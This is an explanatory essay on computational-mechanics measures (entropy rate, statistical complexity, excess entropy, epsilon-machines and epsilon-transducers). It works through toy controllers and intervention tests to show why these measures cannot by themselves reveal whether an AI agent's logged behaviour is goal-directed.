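# Measuring agent-like structure in AI behaviour with computational mechanics

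## What computational mechanics measures

Computational mechanics is a branch of physics and information theory that describes a sequence of events by the smallest model that predicts it as well as possible. Its measures apply to any string of symbols, including records of what an AI system did, such as a robot's motor commands, a game-playing program's moves, or the tool calls of a language-model agent (a language model that operates software step by step). This raises the question of whether someone who has only the record can tell from its statistical structure that the system was pursuing a goal.

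To conclude that a system has goals, an analyst would have to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from noise and from fixed routine. In noise, each action is independent of the ones before it, as when a program picks moves with a random number generator. A fixed routine, such as a lawn sprinkler on a timer, follows a set sequence whatever the system observes. A goal-directed system chooses actions for their effect on some outcome, so its behaviour adjusts when circumstances change. For example, a delivery robot might take another street when its usual one is closed, but a log covering only days when the usual street was open would not show this adjustment.

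### Why entropy is not enough

In computational mechanics, a process is a random sequence of symbols in time, such as coin tosses, an agent's actions, or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The probabilities of all finite blocks of symbols specify the process. The theory assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that these probabilities do not depend on when the observer starts watching.

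Entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, is the natural first thing to compute. For a variable X it is

H[X] = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

in bits, which is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to find out the value of X. Suppose a log contains two actions, 0 and 1, in equal numbers. The entropy of a single action is then one bit. It is one bit if the system tossed a coin each time, and it is also one bit if the system alternated 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, because frequencies ignore order.

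Order comes in with blocks. Let H(L) be the entropy of a block of L consecutive symbols. The entropy rate is the growth of H(L) per symbol when the blocks are long:

h = lim H(L)/L = lim [H(L) − H(L−1)], as L → ∞

h is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next symbol once the observer knows the whole past. The coin has h = 1 and the alternation has h = 0, but processes with quite different organisation can also have the same entropy rate. In *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, Crutchfield and Feldman (2001) describe three binary processes that all have h = 2/3 of a bit per symbol. The golden mean process never produces two 0s in a row and is otherwise random. In the even process, 1s occur only in runs of even length. The random-random-XOR process emits the results of two coin tosses, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they agree.

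Applying a more elaborate formula to the entropy doesn't help either. Shiner, Davison and Landsberg proposed multiplying a system's disorder by one minus its disorder, which gives a small number for both perfect order and pure chance. Crutchfield, Feldman and Shalizi (1999), in *Comment on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*, objected that any two systems with the same disorder then get the same score, however different their structure. For example, if disorder is the entropy rate divided by its maximum, the golden mean, even and random-random-XOR processes described above all score 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9.

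One way to measure the complexity of a process is to ask how much one must know about it to predict it. The physicist Peter Grassberger took this approach in *Toward a quantitative theory of self-generated complexity* (1986). The best-known measure of complexity at the time was Kolmogorov's, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a sequence exactly, which is highest for random sequences. In a talk the same year, *How to measure self-generated complexity*, Grassberger said he wanted quantities that are small for both completely ordered and completely random patterns. In 1989, James Crutchfield and Karl Young extended the idea. They gave working definitions of "state" and "maximally accurate prediction" and renamed Grassberger's measure statistical complexity.

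### Causal states and the two measures

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put these definitions into the form that the field now uses. Take two possible pasts of a process. If both give the same probabilities for every possible future, a predictor loses nothing by treating them as one. A causal state is a class of pasts that are equivalent in this sense:

ε(x) = all pasts x′ for which P(future | x′) = P(future | x)

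The epsilon-machine is named after the function ε, which sorts pasts into classes. It consists of a process's causal states and the transitions between them. Each transition has a symbol and a probability. The current state and the next symbol together determine the next state, so an observer who once knows the state can keep track of it by reading the symbols as they arrive.

Statistical complexity is the entropy of the distribution over causal states,

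C = −Σ P(σ) log₂ P(σ)

where P(σ) is the share of time that the process spends in state σ. It is the memory, in bits, that optimal prediction needs on average. Predictive information, for which physicists more often use the term excess entropy, is the mutual information between past and future:

E = I[past; future] = lim [H(L) − hL], as L → ∞

The excess entropy, E, is the amount by which knowledge of the past reduces uncertainty about the future. In *Synchronizing to the Environment* (2001), Crutchfield and Feldman also call it the "cost of amnesia". An observer who suddenly loses track of a process will overestimate its randomness by a total of E bits before catching up.

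### A coin, an alternation and the golden mean

Every past of a fair coin gives the same distribution over futures, so the coin has a single causal state and its statistical complexity C is 0. All blocks of length L are equally likely, so H(L) = L, which gives an entropy rate h = 1 and an excess entropy E = L − L = 0. Biasing the coin changes h but leaves C and E at zero. For a coin that lands one way 70% of the time, Crutchfield and Feldman give h ≈ 0.881.

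An observer who starts watching the strict alternation at a random moment is equally likely to see a 0 or a 1 first, and can then predict every later symbol with certainty. Pasts that end in 0 form one causal state and pasts that end in 1 form another, each with probability 1/2, so C = 1 bit. Only two blocks are possible at any length (0101… and 1010…), so H(L) = 1 bit for every block length L. This gives h = 0 and E = 1 bit, and that bit is the phase of the cycle.

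The same reasoning gives C = E = log₂ p for any sequence that repeats with period p, so a loop of sixteen symbols scores four bits. The scores depend only on the period, not on which symbols the loop contains. Crutchfield and Feldman compare endless repetitions of 11000, 10101 and 10000, and all have an E of about 2.32 bits. Because the scores of a mindless routine rise without limit as its period grows, a high C or E by itself does not show that an agent is sophisticated.

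The golden mean process mixes chance and constraint. After a 0 the next symbol must be a 1; after a 1 it is a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Only the last symbol matters, so there are two causal states. Call them A (the last symbol was a 1) and B (the last symbol was a 0). From A the machine emits a 1 and stays in A, or emits a 0 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B it always emits a 1 and returns to A. Let a and b be the long-run shares of time in the two states. The process enters B only from A, and on half the occasions when it is in A, so b = a/2. Since a + b = 1, this gives a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, and

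C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = log₂ 3 − 2/3 ≈ 0.918 bits

The next symbol carries one bit of uncertainty in A and none in B, so

h = (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) ≈ 0.667 bits per symbol

Because one symbol of the past is all that a predictor needs, H(L) grows along a straight line from L = 1 onwards, and E is simply H(1) − h. The symbols 1 and 0 occur with frequencies 2/3 and 1/3, so H(1) ≈ 0.918, and

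E = 0.918 − 0.667 = log₂ 3 − 4/3 ≈ 0.252 bits

An optimal predictor of this process thus carries 0.918 bits of memory and gets only 0.252 bits of knowledge about the future in return. Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield (2009), in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes*, trace the gap to information about the state that the future never reveals, and they use the name crypticity for it:

C − E = H[causal state | future]

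To see why C is larger than E, suppose that someone can read the entire future of the process but none of its past, and has to say which state it is in now. If the next symbol is a 0, the state must be A, since B never emits a 0. If the next symbol is a 1, it is equally likely to have come from A (probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3) or from B (probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3). Later symbols don't help, because both routes lead to A and the two futures have the same probabilities from there on. So one bit of uncertainty remains whenever the next symbol is a 1, which happens two-thirds of the time. The average is therefore 2/3 of a bit, which is exactly the difference between C and E. The predictor still has to store this information, because it needs to know that the last symbol was a 0 to be certain that the next will be a 1, even though that 1 looks like any other.

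The even process shows how fragile E is in this respect. Its epsilon-machine is the same diagram with the labels on A's two exits swapped, so a 0 now leaves the process in A and a 1 takes it to B. The entropy rate and the statistical complexity don't change, but E rises to equal C because the future now reveals the state. The number of 1s before the next 0 is even if the process starts in A and odd if it starts in B.

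| Process | Causal states | h (bits per symbol) | C (bits) | E (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict alternation | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Golden mean | 2 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| Even | 2 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

(A recent treatment of the same examples, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, has E equal to C for the golden mean process as well. The calculation above rules that out.)

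A study that scores behaviour by E alone can therefore be misleading, since a process with a low E can still have a good deal of memory. C can also mislead, because it measures the memory of an ideal predictor who sees only the symbols, which need not resemble the memory of the machine that produced them. Crutchfield and Feldman describe a source with three internal states in which one symbol leaves the observer unsure which state the source has reached. An observer who tries to reconstruct that source from its output ends up with infinitely many states. A large C in an AI system's log is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about how much the system itself was keeping track of.

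### What the theorems establish

So far the causal states are only a definition, and one could group pasts in many other ways. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that none of the others does better. Their result on optimal prediction is that, for any grouping R of the pasts and any number L of future symbols,

H[next L symbols | R] ≥ H[next L symbols | causal state]

so a predictor who throws away the past and keeps only the causal state has thrown away nothing useful. They then proved minimality: among all groupings that predict equally well, none has a lower entropy than C. Finally, uniqueness. A grouping that matches the causal states both in predictive power and in entropy is the same grouping, except perhaps for pasts whose total probability is zero.

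The idea behind the proofs is that an optimal grouping never puts two pasts with different forecasts into one class, because a blend of two different forecasts is more uncertain than the forecasts are on average. Each class therefore lies within a single causal state. Knowing the class is then enough to know the causal state, so the entropy of the causal states cannot exceed that of the classes.

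A predictor of the golden mean process could remember whether the last symbol was a 0 and, if it was not, whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. This predictor has three states, which it occupies 3/9, 4/9 and 2/9 of the time, and their entropy is about 1.53 bits. It forecasts no better than the two-state machine, so 0.61 bits of its memory are unnecessary. Without the minimality theorem, anyone could inflate the complexity of a process by adding states that don't improve the forecasts, and C would depend as much on the modeller's choices as on the process.

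These strong results hold only under certain conditions. The causal states are optimal for predicting futures of every length, which is the hardest version of the task. If two pasts differ only in what they imply about the distant future, a predictor that only needs the next few symbols can merge them and save memory. Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume discrete symbols, discrete time, no spatial extent, exact knowledge of all the block probabilities, stationarity, and prediction only from the process's own past. An AI agent's log will usually violate at least three of these assumptions. The log is finite, so an analyst has to estimate the probabilities from data. A system that learns changes its statistics over time, and Shalizi and Crutchfield found it unclear how to relax stationarity in a useful way. An agent also acts on observations that lie outside the record of its actions, so analysing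 it requires the version of the theory for machines with inputs and outputs.

Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use "causal" in an extremely weak sense taken from David Hume, in which one class of event causes another if the other always follows it. They then relax "always" to a fixed distribution over what follows. The method involves no interventions. If the log of a language-model agent shows that a web search regularly precedes an email, the reconstructed states will therefore reflect that succession whether the search results prompted the email or a hidden scheduler issued both commands. The slides for Carnegie Mellon's *36-462 Lecture 12* give "predictive state" as another name for a causal state, and that name is less misleading.

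### Structure without purpose

In *Statistical Measures of Complexity*, Feldman and Crutchfield urge designers of such measures to be clear about what each one measures. The entropy rate h, the statistical complexity C and the predictive information E are calculated only from the probabilities of sequences. Their formulas have no term for outcomes, preferences among outcomes, or the effects of actions. Two systems that produce the same sequences with the same probabilities therefore have the same h, C, E and epsilon-machine, even if only one of them has a goal. For example, a cleaning robot may circle a room because it is tracking dirt that happens to settle evenly, or because a timer is turning its wheels. If the circles are identical, any measure computed from them will have the same value in both cases.

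The founders of computational mechanics set out to measure pattern, so leaving out goals is not a defect in the theory. Shalizi and Crutchfield discuss the choice of actions only in an appendix. There they note that finding the best rule of behaviour requires estimating the utility of every course of action under every hypothesis about the world, and that their own problem is the special case in which the available actions are forecasts. They add that it is easy to invent tasks in which the best rule of behaviour doesn't use the causal states at all. So a perfect predictor may have no goal, and a system may pursue its goal as well as possible without predicting perfectly.

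The theory includes a Control Theorem, a version of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law that a controller can reduce the uncertainty of the thing it controls by at most the controller's own entropy. In Shalizi and Crutchfield's version, the causal state takes the place of the controller, and the theorem becomes H(1) − h ≤ C. For the golden mean process, this gives 0.252 ≤ 0.918. The inequality limits how much fixing the state can make the next symbol more predictable, but it does not supply a purpose that would make a 1 a success and a 0 a failure.

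Two papers in this literature use "agent" to mean an observer. *Synchronizing to the Environment*, by Crutchfield and Feldman, describes an intelligent agent as an observer that builds a model of its surroundings and acts on it. In Crutchfield and Jurgens's paper, the agent observes its environment without acting on it. In both papers, h and E describe the environment that the agent observes. They don't test whether the observed system is itself an agent, which is what someone studying a log of AI behaviour needs to find out.

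The measures can still help in studying goal-directedness. Goal-directed behaviour adjusts to circumstances, so what a system does should depend statistically on what it has observed. Computational mechanics can measure this dependence if the record includes observations as well as actions and the circumstances varied. But even a thorough description of how actions depend on observations leaves open which outcome, if any, the dependence serves. Formal definitions of goal-directedness have to specify that outcome separately.

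## A goal-seeker, a coin and a fixed routine compared by hand

To see how a goal affects the measures, we can apply them to a controller with a known goal in a hypothetical example small enough to calculate by hand. A room is in state 0 or state 1, for example with the light off or on. At each step, a sensor reports the state without error and the controller chooses an action. "Push" flips the state and "wait" leaves it alone. After the action, the state flips with probability 0.1, as if the switch were faulty.

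Four controllers take turns in this room:

- The goal-seeker is there to keep the room in state 1. It pushes when it sees 0 and waits when it sees 1.
- The waiter always waits.
- The coin-tosser pushes or waits with equal probability.
- The alternator pushes, waits, pushes, waits, whatever it sees.

At each step, an analyst records the observation and then the action as a pair. The sequence of pairs is the joint process, and the analyst calculates its statistical complexity C and predictive information E. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) point out in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* that when an agent sees the full state and follows a fixed policy, the joint process reduces to a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the present one. The alternator also keeps a count, but its last action shows where it is in its cycle. So for all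 four controllers, a predictor needs only the latest pair, and E = H(1) − h, as for the golden mean process.

### Four joint processes

The goal-seeker's action always leaves the room in state 1. If the room was in 1 it waited, and if the room was in 0 it pushed. The chance flip then puts the room in 0 with probability 0.1, so the next pair is (1, wait) with probability 0.9 or (0, push) with probability 0.1, whatever happened before. All pasts give the same forecast, so there is one causal state and C = 0. E is also 0, and the entropy rate is the entropy of a single biased toss:

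h = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits per step

With the waiter, the room's state stays the same nine times out of ten. Pasts that end in 0 and pasts that end in 1 give different forecasts, and each kind occurs half the time, so C = 1 bit. The action adds no uncertainty, so H(1) = 1, h = 0.469 and E = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

For the coin-tosser, predicting the next step requires knowing which state the last action left the room in. The pairs (0, wait) and (1, push) both leave it in 0, and the other two pairs leave it in 1, so there are again two equally likely causal states and C = 1 bit. Each step now has two sources of uncertainty, the chance flip (0.469 bits) and the coin (1 bit), so h = 1.469. All four pairs are equally common, so H(1) = 2 and E = 2 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits. The coin raises the entropy rate but doesn't change C or E.

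A predictor of the alternator must know which state the last action left the room in and whether a push or a wait comes next. The four combinations are equally likely, so C = 2 bits. H(1) is also 2 bits, but the only uncertainty is the chance flip, so h = 0.469 and E = 1.531 bits.

| Controller | Time in state 1 | h (bits per step) | C (bits) | E (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | 90% | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
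| Waiter | 50% | 0.469 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 1.469 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Alternator | 50% | 0.469 | 2 | 1.531 |

The alternator has the highest C and E although it has no goal, and the only controller with a goal has the same scores as a biased coin. Taking high C or E as a sign of purpose would therefore rank these controllers in the wrong order.

### Why success lowers the scores

After a chance flip, the waiter's room tends to stay in its new state. The goal-seeker cancels each flip at the next step, so knowing its room's past doesn't help predict what comes next.

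The measured structure shrinks gradually as control improves. Suppose a careless goal-seeker waits when it sees 1 but pushes only half the time when it sees 0. The room is then in state 1 for 83% of the time, and the same calculation gives C ≈ 0.414 and E ≈ 0.181. Both values lie between the waiter's and the perfect goal-seeker's.

Engineers have a version of this result for continuous signals. *Three Laws of Multivariable Feedback Systems* (2014) derives a lower limit on how much a controlled output varies in the feedback systems it covers. The output can reach this limit only if it is Gaussian white noise, in which each value is independent of the others. Such a signal has C = 0 and E = 0.

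Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems by their nature destroy the correlations that statisticians use to infer causes. He simulated a controller that holds a quantity steady against a randomly varying disturbance, using an output that accumulates past errors. The controlled quantity was directly connected to both the output and the disturbance, but its correlation was 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance, both indistinguishable from zero in his set-up. The output and the disturbance, which were connected only through that quantity, had a correlation of −0.999. A longer record or different settings would not have changed the pattern.

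The argument has two limits. First, some goals add structure. If the controller's task were to make the light alternate between on and off, with the same faulty switch, a perfect controller would produce C = 1 and E = 1, because a predictor would have to know whether the light was last on or off. Second, a low score is no better evidence of a goal than a high one. A random number generator that turned the light on with probability 0.9 at each step would produce room states with the same statistics as the goal-seeker's. The goal-seeker's actions, taken alone, also look like those of a random number generator that pushes one time in ten.

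### Looking at the controller alone

Another option is to leave the room out of the calculation and measure how much the controller itself has to remember. The goal-seeker needs 0 bits, since the current reading determines what it does. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) calls this a memoryless channel, meaning that its output depends only on its current input. The coin-tosser and the waiter also need 0 bits. The alternator needs 1 bit, to remember whether it pushed last time. This measure therefore gives the goal-seeker the same score as the coin-tosser, and again gives the highest score to the alternator's fixed routine.

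The mutual information between the current observation and the action works better. The goal-seeker's observation determines its action, so knowing the observation removes all 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the action. The other three controllers ignore the sensor, so their mutual information is 0.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, analysed a single bit under the same two actions, leave and flip. They proved that with these actions a controller can lower the bit's entropy by at most the amount of information it has about the bit, so a controller with no information cannot lower it at all. The goal-seeker reaches that limit. At each step the chance flip adds 0.469 bits of entropy to the room, the controller takes in 0.469 bits of information from the sensor, and its action brings the entropy back to zero. The other three take in nothing, and their rooms spend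 half the time in each state.

But the measure cannot identify the goal. A mirror-image controller that pushes only when it sees 1, and so keeps the room in state 0, also scores 0.469. Its C, E and h are the same as the goal-seeker's too. The symmetry also appears in a result by Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*. They showed that holding a noisy system in a steady condition takes information at least as fast as the system's own dynamics would add entropy once control stopped. For a bit that flips at rate γ, and that a controller keeps in state 0 for a share ρ of the time, the minimum in natural units is

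(2ρ − 1) γ ln[ρ / (1 − ρ)]

which has the same value for ρ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3. The minimum is thus the same for a controller that favours state 0 and for one that favours state 1 equally strongly.

A higher score does not mean better control either. If the chance of a flip in the room is ε, the goal-seeker's mutual information is the entropy of a coin with bias ε. It rises to one bit at ε = 0.5, where the chance flip completely scrambles the room after every action and the goal-seeker does no better than the waiter. Leighton and colleagues also found that for a target of ρ = 0.7, the controller that uses the least information sometimes flips the bit the wrong way by design. Occasional wrong moves in a log are therefore compatible with a controller that meets its target using as little information as possible.

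A low score isn't conclusive either. In Kennaway's simulation, the controller worked well, but the correlation between what it sensed and what it did was close to zero because its output depended on all its accumulated past errors. Correlation is a cruder measure than mutual information, but Kennaway shows in a related example that the mutual information for a capacitor under a varying voltage also vanishes if the analyst samples the system too slowly.

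### A sensor that is right 80% of the time

So far the goal-seeker has needed no memory, but that changes if the sensor reports the true state only 80% of the time. The controller now has to work with a belief state, a probability distribution over the room's two states given everything it has seen and done. One number is enough to describe it, the probability b that the room is in state 1. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) uses the standard method for keeping such beliefs up to date, Bayesian filtering. After a reading of 0, the rule gives

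b′ = 0.2b / [0.2b + 0.8(1 − b)]

and if the controller then waits, the chance flip changes b′ to 0.9b′ + 0.1(1 − b′). Let the controller push whenever its belief in state 1 falls below one half.

Suppose that it starts out certain that the room is in state 1. It waits, gets a reading of 1 and waits again, and its belief is then 0.878. Now comes a reading of 0:

b′ = 0.1757 / (0.1757 + 0.0973) ≈ 0.644

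The belief is still above one half, so the controller waits. The chance flip lowers the belief to 0.615. A second reading of 0 lowers it to 0.285, and the controller pushes. The controller has now responded differently to the same reading, so its action no longer depends on the current reading alone. It must also remember its earlier readings and actions. After the push, its belief is 0.672, low enough that a single reading of 0 makes it push again.

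A controller that pushed at every reading of 0 would keep the room in state 1 for 74% of the time. One that uses memory to track its belief does better, at between 74% and 80%, because it ignores a lone reading of 0 when that reading is more likely to be a sensor error than correct.

The goal is the same in both versions of the room, but the sensor now hides part of the state, and this hidden information is why memory is needed. The controller with the alternating light also needed memory for something its sensor did not show, the phase of the timetable. Hidden information creates the same need even without a goal. Someone who only wants to forecast the sensor's readings in the waiter's room must keep a belief about the true state, and new sequences of readings keep producing new beliefs. The waiter's joint process had two causal states when the sensor was exact and now has infinitely many,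 although the waiter still has no memory and no goal.

Baltieri and colleagues give a similar example, in which one action resets a hidden bit to a fair coin flip and the other holds it in place. The agent sees only noisy readings of the bit, so arbitrarily long holds lead to infinitely many beliefs about its value. But when they connected this environment to a three-state controller that never holds more than twice in a row, the joint process had only five causal states. The controller simplified the joint process without having a goal for the bit, since it follows a pattern of resets and holds and prefers neither value.

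A large C for an AI agent may therefore reflect how much of the task is hidden from it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this complication by giving a language model a full view of the grid it had to cross, so it needed no memory or beliefs about hidden states. They also noted that language-model agents do badly in partly hidden grids, where it is hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

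### Forcing the room to 0

Unlike the measures so far, the next test requires the analyst to intervene, by forcing the room into state 0 and checking which controller restores it to state 1. With the exact sensor, the goal-seeker detects state 0 and pushes, and the room is in state 1 at the next step with probability 0.9. The waiter does not push, so the room returns to state 1 only by chance. For a room forced into either state, the table gives the probability of finding it in state 1 after one step and after two. The alternator's figures are averages over the two points in its cycle at which the intervention can occur.

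| Controller | Forced to 0, one step later | Forced to 0, two steps later | Forced to 1, one step later | Forced to 1, two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mirror image (seeks 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Waiter | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alternator | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

This test separates the goal-seeker from its mirror image, which no measure in the earlier calculations could do. Any two consecutive steps of the alternator include exactly one push, so two steps after the room is forced to 0, the alternator has returned it to 1 in 82% of cases. An analyst who ran only that check could easily mistake the alternator for a slightly unreliable goal-seeker. Forcing the room to 1 shows the difference, because the alternator then moves it to 0 just as readily. Samengo (2017), in *The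 role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, similarly argues that a single trip doesn't show that a car drives itself, and that observers have to see it arrive from many starting points and in varying traffic.

In this room, an analyst could get the same information from a long enough log, because chance flips already put the goal-seeker in state 0 one time in ten. Without chance flips, a goal-seeker and a waiter that both started in state 1 would produce identical records, with (1, wait) repeated forever. C, E, h and the mutual information would all be zero, and only an intervention could tell the two apart.

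Kennaway describes the general method, called the Test for the Controlled Variable, which he takes from William Powers. The experimenter applies a disturbance and looks for variables that stay roughly constant even though it ought to change them. If something else changes so as to oppose the disturbance, it may be the output of a control system. The disturbance has to be one that the system can handle. The test also does not establish exactly what the system senses, which may be something closely connected with the measured variable.

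However, restoration alone does not prove control, because a ball in a bowl also rolls back after a nudge. If the room had a spring that returned it to state 1, the waiter would pass the test too. Kennaway distinguishes the ball from a controller by their response to a steady force. The ball stays displaced for as long as the force lasts, while the controller in his simulation drives the error back to zero. In the room, the analyst can check whether the room still returns to state 1 when the controller is disconnected.

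Arghal and colleagues ran tests of this kind on a language-model agent, GPT-OSS-20B. They rotated, reflected and transposed their grids and swapped the start with the goal. The agent performed about equally well on the altered grids, which counts against a preference for particular layouts. But when they added a key that served no purpose, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. So the agent headed for the stated goal, but it sometimes moved towards objects that only looked like goals.

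Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, pushed computer-use agents off course partway through tasks the agents had previously completed. A recovery counted as successful if the remaining actions of the original run still led to the original outcome. This criterion resembles the definition of a causal state because both compare situations by what follows from them. The agents rarely recovered when left to carry on as usual, but their success rate rose more than tenfold when they were explicitly told to return to the earlier state. An agent can therefore fail a perturbation test even if it can restore the state. Because the criterion required a return to the old path, an agent with a low score may also still have been heading for its goal by another route.

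## Agents as machines from observations to actions

Forcing the room into state 0 showed how each controller reacts to one situation. Doing the same for every possible sequence of observations would give a complete description of each controller's behaviour. In computational mechanics, the standard form of such a description is the epsilon-transducer, the counterpart of the epsilon-machine for systems that turn inputs into outputs. Barnett and Crutchfield worked out its theory.

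### How the epsilon-transducer groups histories

The theory starts from a channel, a rule that gives the probabilities of all output sequences for each input sequence. For an agent, the inputs are its observations and the outputs are its actions. The rule must not change over time, and outputs must not depend on future inputs.

A history is the record of all inputs and outputs so far. To sort histories into causal states, take two of them and imagine feeding the system the same future inputs after each. If the outputs then have the same probabilities, and this holds for every possible sequence of future inputs, the two histories belong to one causal state:

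(x, y) ~ (x′, y′) if P(future outputs | future inputs, x, y) = P(future outputs | future inputs, x′, y′) for all future inputs

Here x stands for the past inputs and y for the past outputs. For each state and input, the transitions give the probability of each output and the state that follows it. The current state, input and output together determine the next state.

The epsilon-machine of the joint process also groups histories of inputs and outputs, but it predicts the inputs as well as the outputs, so it depends on how probable the inputs are. The transducer predicts only the outputs, given the inputs. It separates two histories if there is any input to which the system would respond differently after one than after the other, even if that input never occurs.

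One of Barnett and Crutchfield's example transducers alternates between copying its binary input and flipping it. It has two causal states, because its future behaviour depends only on the inputs and on whether it will copy or flip next. If the inputs are fair coin tosses, the outputs alone also look like fair coin tosses, with C = 0. The transducer has C = 1 bit, but an analyst can find its two states only by comparing outputs with inputs. To find such states in an agent, the analyst needs a log of its observations as well as its actions.

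The theorems on optimal prediction, minimality and uniqueness carry over from epsilon-machines, but the amount of memory now depends on the system's inputs. Another of the examples outputs a 1 only if its current and previous inputs are both 0, so it has to remember one input. If the inputs are all 1s, it stays in one state and C = 0. If they are fair coin tosses, it spends half its time in each of two states and C = 1. An agent's statistical complexity therefore means little without a description of the environment.

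Barnett and Crutchfield remove this dependence by taking the highest value of C over all input processes. This gives one number per channel but doesn't separate reactive systems from routines. A channel that ignores its input and emits the golden mean process scores 0.918 bits, while the goal-seeker in the room scores 0.

### Three models of one interaction

When an agent interacts with an environment, each one's outputs are the other's inputs. Baltieri and colleagues separate three things that an analyst could model in this loop:

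- The environment channel gives the probabilities of observations for any sequence of actions.
- The agent channel gives the probabilities of actions for any sequence of observations.
- The joint process gives the probabilities of the observations and actions that actually occur when the two are connected.

The environment and agent channels each have an epsilon-transducer, and the joint process, which has no outside input, has an ordinary epsilon-machine. (By the chain rule of probability, any joint process splits into two channels of this kind, so the existence of an "agent channel" is no evidence of agency.)

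The paper's reset-and-hold example from the previous section shows how far the three can differ. Action 0 resets the hidden bit to the result of a fair coin toss, action 1 leaves it unchanged, and a noisy reading of the bit follows each action. The paper allows any error rate below one half; here it is 20%.

The controller has three modes, α, β and γ. In α it resets the bit and moves to β. In β it holds the bit. If the reading is then 1, the controller moves to γ, and if it is 0, the controller returns to α. In γ it holds the bit again and returns to α.

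The environment channel has infinitely many causal states, because they must allow prediction of the readings for any sequence of actions, including holding the bit for a very long time. Predicting the next reading requires the odds that the bit is 1. A reset makes these odds 1 to 1, then each reading of 1 multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each reading of 0 divides them by 4. If the reset and the holds that follow it all give readings of 1, the odds go 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on, and the probability that the bit is 1 rises from 0.8 to 0.941, 0.985 and 0.996. Each value implies a different probability that the next hold will give another 1 (0.680, 0.765, 0.791 and 0.798), so each belongs to a different causal state, and every further reading of 1 adds another.

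The agent channel has three states, one for each mode. In α the controller's next action is 0, and in β and γ it is 1. β and γ differ in what the controller does if it gets a reading of 1 after that action. From β it holds again, and from γ it resets. The controller reacts to readings by a fixed rule and keeps no estimate of the odds, so none of this depends on a belief about the bit.

A predictor of the joint process has to forecast both the actions and the readings, so it needs the mode and, where it affects the forecast, the probability that the bit is 1. In α this probability is irrelevant because the controller is about to reset the bit. In β it is 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the reading after the reset. In γ it is 0.941 if both readings since the reset were 1, and 0.5 if the first was 0 and the second 1, because the two readings cancel out. The joint process therefore has five causal states: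 one in α, two in β and two in γ.

| Model | Question it answers | Causal states |
|---|---|---|
| Environment channel | What readings would follow any sequence of actions? | infinitely many |
| Agent channel | What actions would follow any sequence of readings? | 3 |
| Joint process | How will this log continue? | 5 |

Planning a better controller requires the environment model, since a better controller might hold the bit for longer. Predicting how the existing controller would behave with a different sensor or hidden bit requires the agent model. The joint model is enough to forecast the log, but it no longer applies if the controller or the environment changes.

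The state counts also don't combine simply. Baltieri and colleagues show that the joint process has at most as many states as the product of the other two counts, but only under extra assumptions about how the parts fit together. Here the product is infinite, so the bound is uninformative. The controller spends 40%, 40% and 20% of its time in α, β and γ, which gives the agent channel a C of about 1.52 bits. The joint process has a C of about 2.10 bits. An analyst who reported the joint process's complexity as the agent's would include 0.58 bits that describe uncertainty about the hidden bit.

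### What a log leaves open

Of the three processes, an analyst directly observes only the joint process. The log of the reset-and-hold controller never contains three consecutive holds, so it provides no evidence about the readings that would follow a third.

Baltieri and colleagues define a support-restricted model, which covers only the inputs that can occur, given the history, when this agent and this environment are connected. For any other input, it returns a failure symbol and enters a sink state that it never leaves. In the example, the support-restricted environment model has six states, the five of the joint process plus the sink, while the unrestricted model has infinitely many. They prove that the joint process always determines the support-restricted models completely, and that each of these has at most one more state than the joint process. Neither is guaranteed for the unrestricted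 models.

The same limit applies to what a log can reveal about an agent. It doesn't matter in the example, because the noisy sensor can produce any sequence of readings, so a long enough log would show how the controller reacts to all of them. With a perfect sensor, however, the reading after a hold would always match the reading after the reset. Suppose a second controller decides whether to hold again based on the reading after the reset, and ignores the reading after the hold. With a perfect sensor, the two controllers' logs would have identical statistics. If someone then fitted the 80% sensor, the two readings would disagree in 32% of cycles, and in each of those cycles one controller would hold again while the other reset.

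Viewed as a channel, a fixed routine gives its actions the same probabilities whatever the observations, unlike a flexible policy. A log can rule out a fixed routine by showing that the system acted differently in the same state after different observations, but it cannot confirm one, because an observation that never occurred might have changed the system's behaviour.

A learned routine is harder to recognise because it does react to observations. Suppose a delivery robot took a particular detour whenever its usual street was closed. It might have planned the detour on a map, or learned one fixed response to a closed street. If nothing else ever went wrong, both kinds of robot have the same support-restricted agent model, and an analyst can't tell them apart from the log, however long it is. The analyst would have to close the detour too. More generally, to find out whether an agent is flexible,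 an evaluator has to supply observations that its usual environment doesn't produce and on which a planner and a learned routine would act differently.

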